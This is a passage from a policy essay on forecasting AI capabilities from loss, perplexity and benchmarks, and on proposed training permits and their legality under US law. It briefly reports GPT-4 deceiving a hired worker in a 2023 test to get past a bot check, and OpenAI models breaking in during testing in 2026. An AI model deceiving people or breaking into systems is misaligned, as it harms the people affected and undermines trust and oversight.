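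Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps are tenfold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written by METR's own staff, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

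Real work differs even more from the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI in their own research. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks were messier than METR's and were measured differently, so forecasting error doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap does suggest that forecasting danger from benchmarks alone would raise many false alarms. The same gap need not apply to misuse, since one success in a hundred attempts can be enough for a hacker.

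### OpenAI's record of its own loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity is the loss in another form:

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that last model. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

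In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecaster using the older rate would have expected a drop of less than 0.02 over nine months, while the newer rate gives nearly 0.12. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times, depending on how its researchers draw the trend.

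This doesn't contradict the 2023 GPT-4 forecast, in which OpenAI's engineers predicted the loss of one run whose recipe they knew. Nobody outside the company could have used a scaling law to predict when its researchers would find a better recipe. One commentator, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited all at once from the research it had accumulated. If so, the earlier years were unusually slow and the sudden change may not continue. The evidence for this explanation is mostly circumstantial, but the explanation fits the timing.

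There are doubts about the record itself. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's test sample is small, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. It also notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but Epoch's index and a similar one from METR showed no matching acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Pretraining loss does not measure that skill, which benchmarks reward.

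Pachocki's own forecast shows how little anyone can infer about a model's abilities from its loss. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He adds, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), that he cannot say which abilities these will be and that today's tests may not cover them.

### Kaplan's reply and the trouble with planned compute

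Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and that developers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection was that it misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The following figures from his post appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores are from Anthropic's own capability index.

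| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but the gap between their scores on Epoch AI's index is as large as the gain ordinary models made in more than two years. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored well below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

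Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders' estimates had usually been higher. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. President Biden's executive order used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a threshold, and California's law on frontier AI still does. A regulator who examined only training runs above that threshold could have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

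If researchers find a training recipe that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, a run of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations can produce a model as capable as one that previously took 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The planned compute then falls below the threshold. A regulator could lower the threshold each year, but it would need to know how fast recipes were improving, and developers usually keep that secret.

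Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A low enough compute threshold can still serve as the first filter that Heim and Koessler proposed, but above it, planned compute is now poor evidence of which model will be the most dangerous.

Reinforcement learning is partly predictable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. In their largest run, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 hours and correctly predicted performance at 100,000. But they had to finish half of the run before making this prediction, and they tested the model on the same kind of problems it had trained on. A developer could learn little from such a curve about whether practice at mathematics would also make a model better at hacking.

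Tools make the error larger. In 2024 OpenAI reported that the same GPT-4 model solved 2.7% of a set of software problems with an early version of the program that feeds it files and runs its code, and 28.3% with a better version. Further training causes a similar problem because a company or a thief can train a finished model on a narrow skill. Before training, a forecaster would have to predict both what the developer will build and what other people will later do with it.

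### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI wants to use its measure for more than research. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become compared with people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

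Their suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed using alongside others. He wanted developers to stop at a first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard, for example with a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on compute. An improved training recipe lowers perplexity, so a developer cannot stay within the limit just by training more efficiently. Developers also forecast perplexity better than any other quantity, and they can check it at any point during pretraining. A company could promise before training to stop at a loss of 0.70 and have a good idea of how much compute it would need to reach that loss.

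Next-token prediction is an odd way to compare AI with people, however. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that people were worse at it than even a small version of GPT-3. Models passed the human level on this measure years ago, long before they could do most human work, so a limit relative to people would have to be defined using other tests.

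Comparing losses between companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 320 with an average loss of 0.70. The second looks better, but its total loss is 224, against 200 for the first. Developers can correct for this by measuring the loss per character. Agreeing on which text to test on is harder. Each company now uses its own private code, and if they shared a sample, someone would have to make sure that nobody trained on it.

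A company near a limit would also have a reason to make its score worse. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could easily raise perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage would be easy but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate. Perplexity can mislead even when nobody manipulates it, because it depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always more accurate.

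Kaplan's most serious objection is that companies obeying the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. He warns that this "may be a more dangerous path" (The Rupture Brief, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). He prefers a combination of measures and suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies. OpenAI's two essays do not name an outside body to check the scores. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is strong against a limit on perplexity alone. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a second limit on abilities after reinforcement learning, but those abilities are much harder to forecast.

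### What a reactor designer or a toxicologist has that an AI developer lacks

An AI developer's forecast of loss compares well with the calculations in a reactor application. OpenAI extrapolated over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and was nearly right, while the AEC's method for calculating emergency cooling was much too pessimistic. But no equation connects a model's loss to its ability to do something harmful, such as break into a hospital's computers. A reactor designer can continue the calculation from the heat in the fuel to the temperature at which the metal tubes fail, and from there to the amount of radioactivity that could escape.

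Toxicologists also lack such an equation, but they have records of many compounds that companies tested first in animals and then in people, and they can use these records to estimate how often animal tests miss a harm. There is no similar collection of forecasts that AI developers made before training and later checked against the finished models' dangerous abilities. Most of the public evidence comes from a few companies, which can choose which of their forecasts to publish.

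Small models can also fail to reveal a danger, as the monkeys did in the tests of TGN1412. The monkeys could not show the dangerous reaction because their effector memory T cells did not carry CD28, the receptor that the drug bound to. Similarly, when a small model fails every step of a cyberattack, a developer learns little about what a model a thousand times larger could do. The most recent large model is a better guide, as long as the next one is only a little more capable and the training recipe has not changed much.

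Developers could improve the evidence by writing down what they expect each model to do and publishing the results afterwards, including where their predictions were wrong. Some proposals for training permits would compare each checkpoint with a tolerance range around the forecast. Without a record of past predictions and results, nobody can say how wide that range should be for anything except the loss.

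## What training permits have been proposed, and would US law allow them?

Neither the EU nor any American state requires a developer to get permission before it trains an AI model. Several laws require notice or preparation, and since 2023 researchers and members of Congress have proposed requiring permits. Congress could probably require a training permit under the US Constitution, provided that the permit dealt with dangerous abilities and did not regulate the opinions a model expresses. An agency that tried to create a permit requirement without a new statute would probably lose in court.

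### Laws that require notice but not permission

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will cross it. A forecast can therefore trigger the duty, and developers often know before training begins that they will cross the threshold. In its notice, the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. The developer can start training without waiting for an answer, but it must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

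President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report test results, planned training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and how they would protect those runs from attack. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on training that a company planned to do within six months. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

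California came closer to regulating training itself with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) says was meant to address concerns about the largest and most powerful AI systems. The bill applied to training runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. Before starting one, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a protocol for testing it and preventing "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. No official had to approve the protocol, but the state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the law.

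Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law that singled out models by cost and size could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which strengthens his objection.

The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to get permission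 to train a model. California can fine a developer that fails to publish or follow its framework, but it cannot stop a training run on the basis of an alarming forecast by the developer.

### Salvador's training permit, step by step

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes in detail how a permit could work, adapting the FAA's procedure for certifying new types of aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would follow each large model from the first plans to public use. Work would stop at a series of hold points until the developer had met the condition specified for each.

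The developer would first report how much compute it planned to use. Runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations or fewer would normally be exempt from the rest of the process. No existing model exceeded that threshold when Salvador chose it. The agency could still require review of a run slightly below the threshold, or one with an unusual design or unusual expected abilities. It would now need to use that exception often, because so many capable models fall below the threshold.

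A developer above the line would then apply for a training authorisation. A board of officials and independent experts in machine learning would review the application, which has five parts:

1. **Model details.** The developer describes the model's architecture, its training data and the way it plans to release the model.
2. **Training timeline.** It states how many operations it will use, and when it will do the pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
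3. **Capability forecasts.** It predicts the model's test scores at a series of checkpoints, gives a tolerance range for each prediction and supplies the evidence behind it.
4. **Safety measures.** It says how it will test the checkpoints and shows that its protections could handle abilities somewhat beyond those it expects.
5. **Security.** It names data centres that can withstand the attackers likely to want the model, and protects any other place that holds the model or the credentials to reach it.

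The capability forecasts determine how strict the safety and security measures must be. A developer that overestimates its model's capabilities pays for protection it does not need, and one that underestimates them risks a stoppage. Salvador expects these consequences to push developers towards accurate predictions. They probably would for the central estimate, but a developer could still avoid a stoppage by claiming to be very unsure and setting a wide tolerance range. The board could refuse a range it found unreasonable, but Salvador would accept wide ranges for novel models and have developers narrow them as training proceeds.

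Once the board had verified the application, the developer could start training. Inspectors would check that the run matched the authorisation. The developer would test each checkpoint after some fine-tuning to bring out abilities that the raw model may not show. Suppose the developer had forecast that halfway through the run the model would complete 40% of a set of hacking exercises, with a tolerance range of 32% to 48%. A score of 45% would require no action, but after a score of 60% the developer would have to revise its forecasts for the rest of the run.

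Salvador would not require the developer to explain the surprise, because often nobody can. The developer could restore the agency's confidence if later checkpoints matched the revised forecast, or if it gave other good reasons to think the new abilities were not a serious concern. If the revised forecast pointed to a much more capable model, the developer would have to strengthen its safety and security measures. In extreme cases the board could force a pause. Salvador's example is a model that equals the best existing ones after a third of its training and is still expected to improve substantially.

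The board could also pause a run if the revised forecast would probably have led it to refuse permission at the start. Under that test, the board would have to ignore the money already spent, as Justice Brennan assumed the AEC would do with Fermi 1. Justice Douglas would have doubted that a board could do so.

While training continued, the agency would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them. Doing this during the run saves time and lets the agency take account of checkpoint results. A nuclear plant's ITAAC, by contrast, are fixed before construction. After training, the developer would run the experiments, and the board would decide whether to certify the model and for what uses.

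In aviation, such requirements can be very exact. For instance, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet above the runway. A new design may need extra rules, and the FAA added 32 for the Airbus A380. Salvador concedes that it will be hard to write a complete list of requirements for an AI model and to find experiments that prove a model meets them. This difficulty affects the release decision more than the training permit, but a developer might hesitate to spend a billion dollars on a run without knowing what requirements the finished model would have to meet.

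Salvador also acknowledges that a developer could cheat by faking its results, secretly using an unapproved model inside the company, or releasing a different model from the one the board had certified. Salvador would let the government start by requiring approval only before release and add the training permit later, when models had become more attractive to thieves. Theft is thus the main reason for the training permit. The break-ins during testing in July 2026 are another reason, one that gets much less attention in the proposal.

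### From notice to approval in stages

Belfield would reach a similar point more gradually. Companies would first have to tell the government about planned frontier runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment for each run, covering expected capabilities, security and plans for testing. Outside assessors could comment on it. The assessment could take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those some countries require for nuclear plants. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators now do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. Release would require a further approval.

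Belfield's proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, who could not go ahead with a training run unless the regulator was assured that the risks were low enough. Under Salvador's scheme, a developer could get permission to train a dangerous model if its forecast was sound and its protections were strong enough. Belfield's standard is simpler to state, but it leaves the regulator to decide what level of risk is low enough.

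Belfield has the more detailed answer to secret training. Governments could allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Auditors could then send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an unreported training run, and auditors could detect this without seeing what the chip was computing.

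The plan depends on frontier training staying expensive and easy to notice. Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if training methods improved significantly or if developers could spread runs across many sites. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress suggests that training methods are improving significantly. The largest companies are still easy to find, but there is less reason to watch only them.

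*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) suggests that the owner of a data centre, the company that trains a model there and whoever releases it could each need a separate licence. Alternatively, the government could require only a release licence but make it conditional on how the developer had trained the model. A company that had neglected security during training would then be unable to sell the model. The government would not have to forecast anything, and the company would bear the risk of refusal, as the owner of a reactor does under a construction permit. This would not prevent theft or damage that occurred before the company applied for the licence.

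Smith considered placing a licensing office in the Commerce Department or the Energy Department, and members of Congress have introduced bills involving each. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce, and it included a warning that new rules should not shut out new companies. In 2026 a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would have required the Energy Department to develop certification procedures and licensing requirements. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, replied that established developers might cope with such a system but start-ups would not, and that American products would fall behind those from countries without the costs of licensing.

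That objection is strongest against a licence that every AI company must have. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2026) describes such a plan, which would require any AI company doing business in the United States to have a federal charter. A permit for only the largest training runs would spare most start-ups, at least until better methods let them train dangerous models cheaply.

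### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's first proposal, in March 2026, was a moratorium on new AI data centres. According to Gizmodo, it would have lasted until Congress passed laws that met several conditions, including government approval of AI systems before release.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House). *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would ban building or releasing any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Work on any system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations would stop at once, and could resume after a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear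 rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

Those rules would require developers to submit plans for review before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, leaves the review process for the department to establish. The department could therefore ask for checkpoint forecasts like Salvador's, or accept a much vaguer plan.

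The bill would halt training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same threshold at which the EU requires notification. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the pause would cover runs half that size. It would cover many capable models that a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would miss, but also many that are no more dangerous than products people have used for years. The pause also has no fixed length, so Congress could keep it in place by refusing to fund the department, without ever voting for a permanent halt.

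Roll Call reports that Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 falsely told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment to explain why it needed help with a puzzle meant to keep out bots. If the ability to deceive anyone were enough, the ban would cover systems already on the market. The sponsors' summary suggests a milder reading for some dangerous abilities, since it calls for the agency to supervise their removal.

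Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would have to give the secretary of the department complete access to their data centres and computer systems. The secretary could also redefine advanced AI as the technology developed. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison or a 10-year ban from the industry, and the sponsors want a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

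PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass. Democrats have since won a majority in Congress, and Wilkins reports growing support, though moderate Democrats have not yet committed. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake because better systems could speed up medical research and lower families' costs. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, wanted a more measured approach. Some critics preferred voluntary commitments, and Casar replied that no other industry gets to set rules by its own tolerance for risk.

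### A narrower power to block a model

Developers have proposed federal rules that would apply later than a training permit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two proposals that appeared eight days apart. Under OpenAI's proposal, an evaluator would examine models but could not block their release. Under Anthropic's, models would undergo tests modelled on the FAA's, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Only Anthropic's proposal meets Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation.

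A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October 2026 would give the government a narrow power to block a model. Critics attacked how dangerous a model would have to be before the government could act. A Futurism headline described the threshold as a model poised to kill more than 50 people. The number has a precedent in California's SB 53, which counts an incident as catastrophic if a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But in SB 53 the number mainly determines which risks a developer must write about. If it were a condition for blocking a model, an official would have to predict deaths on that scale.

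How high that bar is in practice depends on who must prove what. If the developer has to show that its model could not cause such a disaster, the power could be quite strong. If the government has to show that the model probably would, it might almost never succeed, because so little evidence links test scores to real-world deaths.

In July 2026, lawmakers responded to the break-in by OpenAI's models with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). This power would resemble a clinical hold on a drug trial, but without the application that normally comes first. The government could act quickly once it knew of a danger, but developers would not have to describe their models in advance, so officials might learn of the danger only from the damage it caused.

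### Federal vetting without a stated standard

Even without a licensing law, the government already examines some models before release. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements provided for testing, research and advice but set no score that a model had to reach. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

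Pre-release vetting continued in 2026, and critics objected that the government had not stated its standards. Without knowing the standard, developers cannot design a model to meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat two companies alike. The government has some reason not to publish every test, since that would help developers train their models to pass, but an agency can keep the test questions secret and still publish the level of risk it will accept.

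The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would supply some of what is missing. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, it would establish CAISI in law and define terms including acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation and the independent organisations that would verify developers' work.

Voluntary vetting can also become compulsory in practice if a company fears losing government contracts or facing an investigation. The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of those it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Court treated this as censorship without the protections a formal system would have needed. A developer would have to prove similar pressure, and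 merely being offered free testing would not be enough.

### Would a training permit be a prior restraint?

A prior restraint forbids speech before it happens, and American courts presume that such a rule is unconstitutional. A developer refused a training permit could argue that the refusal is a prior restraint, because a model consists of code and produces text. It could cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a mathematician needed a licence under the government's export rules to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held that the rules were a prior restraint, because they gave officials too much discretion and set no firm limits on delay. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects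 source code.

Courts have nevertheless let the government regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at the unlocking. The government could defend a training permit in the same way, by arguing that the permit is aimed at what the finished system can do, such as break into a hospital's computers, and that training doesn't publish anything. A ban on releasing a model's weights to the public would raise a harder question, because that is much closer to publishing a document.

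The developer could reasonably answer the point about publication by citing *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A government cannot avoid the First Amendment by regulating the materials used to produce speech instead of the speech itself. The analogy is imperfect because Minnesota had singled out the press without an adequate reason, whereas a permit would have a safety purpose unrelated to publishing. The analogy would be very close if Congress required permits only of companies whose chatbots had produced output it disliked.

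A court that accepted the safety purpose would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the permit served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Courts applying this test have accepted legislators' forecasts. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), which concerned a law that made cable companies carry local channels, Justice Kennedy wrote that "sound policymaking often requires legislators to forecast future events". In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forced the app's sale or closure, largely because of what China might do with its users' data in future.

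A permit would be much more vulnerable in court if it depended on a model's opinions. Salvador's possible certification requirements include limits on bias and misinformation, with a test that measures how often a model gives prejudiced answers. An official who applied such limits would be deciding what a widely used source of information may say about race or politics. Those requirements apply at the release stage of the scheme, but a court might strike down the whole process if it could not separate them from the rest. Congress could avoid the problem by limiting the permit to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and escape from human control.

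Instructions for making a weapon fall between these cases, since the danger lies in the information itself. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the order. The order suggests that a judge may accept even a true prior restraint when the feared harm is large enough, but one district court's ruling is weak support for a licensing system.

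If courts treated the permit as a restraint on speech, it would have to meet the procedural requirements of *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time, to go to court promptly if it wanted to stop a film, and to bear the burden of proof there. Belfield's standard would fail under *Freedman* because it puts the burden on the developer, and so would an indefinite pause like the one Sanders and Casar propose. Both could survive if the courts regard training as conduct, so that classification is the most important constitutional question about the permit.

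### How much Congress would have to decide

An agency would find it hard to base a training permit on existing law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop EPA from pushing power companies away from coal under a little-used section of an old statute. Deciding who may train the leading AI models would surely be important enough for the doctrine to apply. The Biden order based its reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president a recognised power to collect information from industry. Stretching that power to let the government veto training would invite the same objection.

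Courts have also become less willing to defer to an agency's view of its own authority. In the Fermi 1 case, Brennan gave weight to the AEC's consistent practice. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. An agency's long practice may still persuade them, but a new AI regulator would have no past practice to cite.

A clear statute would answer this objection, but it could still be challenged under the rule that Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The secretary's freedom to redefine advanced AI under the Sanders and Casar bill looks vulnerable, particularly since violators could go to prison. But the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it let the attorney general temporarily ban drugs, with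 criminal penalties for making them, because Congress had specified what to consider. In 2025, it upheld the system by which the Federal Communications Commission sets charges to fund telephone and internet subsidies.

Congress could easily write a training permit law that is legally safer than the broadest of these. It could set the first compute threshold itself, name the dangerous abilities that justify refusing a permit, and require the agency to explain how any new threshold reflects developments in training methods. The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC much less guidance, since it does not define "adequate protection," yet it has governed reactors for seven decades.

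### Evidence, reasons and a hearing

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court sets aside an agency decision that is arbitrary. The agency must consider the relevant evidence and connect it rationally to its decision, as the Supreme Court explained in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983). If the agency rejects a written application, the Act entitles the applicant to prompt notice and a brief statement of the reasons. A regulator therefore could not lawfully refuse a permit by saying only that a model seemed too powerful.

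The government's best precedent is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear power. When the NRC licensed reactors, it assumed that long-term storage of their waste would release nothing into the environment, which nobody could test. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent and told judges to be at their most deferential when the NRC was "making predictions, within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science". The NRC had helped its case by acknowledging the uncertainty and making other assumptions that were deliberately cautious.

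A developer could cite in reply the 1980 benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The Labor Department had tightened the limit on workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukaemia, because it assumed that no level was safe. Four justices, whose opinion controlled the result, held that the department first had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk. The department did not have to be certain, but it needed more than an assumption. An AI regulator that refused a permit because unknown abilities might emerge would be in a similar position, with no reliable record of earlier capability forecasts to support its decision.

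Much of the difference between the two cases came from the statutes, so Congress could resolve the question by requiring the developer to show that a run is safe enough. The agency could then lawfully refuse a permit because evidence was missing, much as regulators already can for first human trials and new chemicals. That rule would also make refusal very easy, so Congress would have to specify what evidence is sufficient. Otherwise the agency could keep asking for more.

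Due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away life, liberty or property, gives a developer less protection before it has a permit than afterwards. A company applying for a permit that an agency may refuse usually has no property right in it. A company that already has a permit and has spent a billion dollars on a run has a much stronger claim to notice and a hearing. It would also have a claim to know the rule in advance. Courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to follow, and a developer might fairly ask which "domains or tasks" count when someone compares its unfinished model with a human.

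Secret evidence would also cause legal problems. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell wind farms near a navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled two years later that the government should have let the company see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. Under that ruling, an AI regulator could keep classified tests secret, but it could not cite national security to withhold the unclassified evidence as well.

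A board could probably impose Salvador's forced pause on a training run immediately, if it gave the developer a prompt hearing afterwards. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires written notice and a chance to comply before an agency suspends a licence, but it makes an exception when public health or safety requires faster action. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to halt a dangerous mine immediately, as long as the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards. A hearing within days would suit a developer whose chips stood idle, but the board would have to show by then why a checkpoint's score was dangerous and not merely unexpected, so it would need testers who could work just as fast.

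## Which licensing tools would work for AI training, and which would not?

A training permit could be lawful and still fail to protect anyone. Of the tools used to regulate reactors, drugs, chemicals and rockets, those most likely to work for AI training control a developer's security, its testing and how quickly it exposes a model to the world, because outsiders can check those things. The least promising tools rely on a single number to predict how dangerous the finished model will be.

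### Does AI training meet the conditions for approval regulation?

Carpenter and Ezell used the history of drug regulation to work out what approval regulation needs. The regulator must be able to define the product, identify the firms that make it, measure its risks, check whether firms run the required tests, and enforce its limits.

At the end of 2026 it was still hard to define the product that an AI license would cover. A drug is a molecule, so regulators can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same one, but a model changes whenever someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, and the regulator has to decide which changes create a new product. A training run is easier to define because it has a start and a planned amount of compute, although a developer can blur the boundary between runs by continuing from an old checkpoint. A ban on AI that improves itself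 would be harder to write. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether such a ban would cover a developer that uses a coding agent to improve its training pipeline.

AI training comes closest to meeting the condition about firms, since the leading developers are well known. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest presumably runs finished models, but its owners could also use it to train new ones. As training gets cheaper, a regulator will have to watch more firms.

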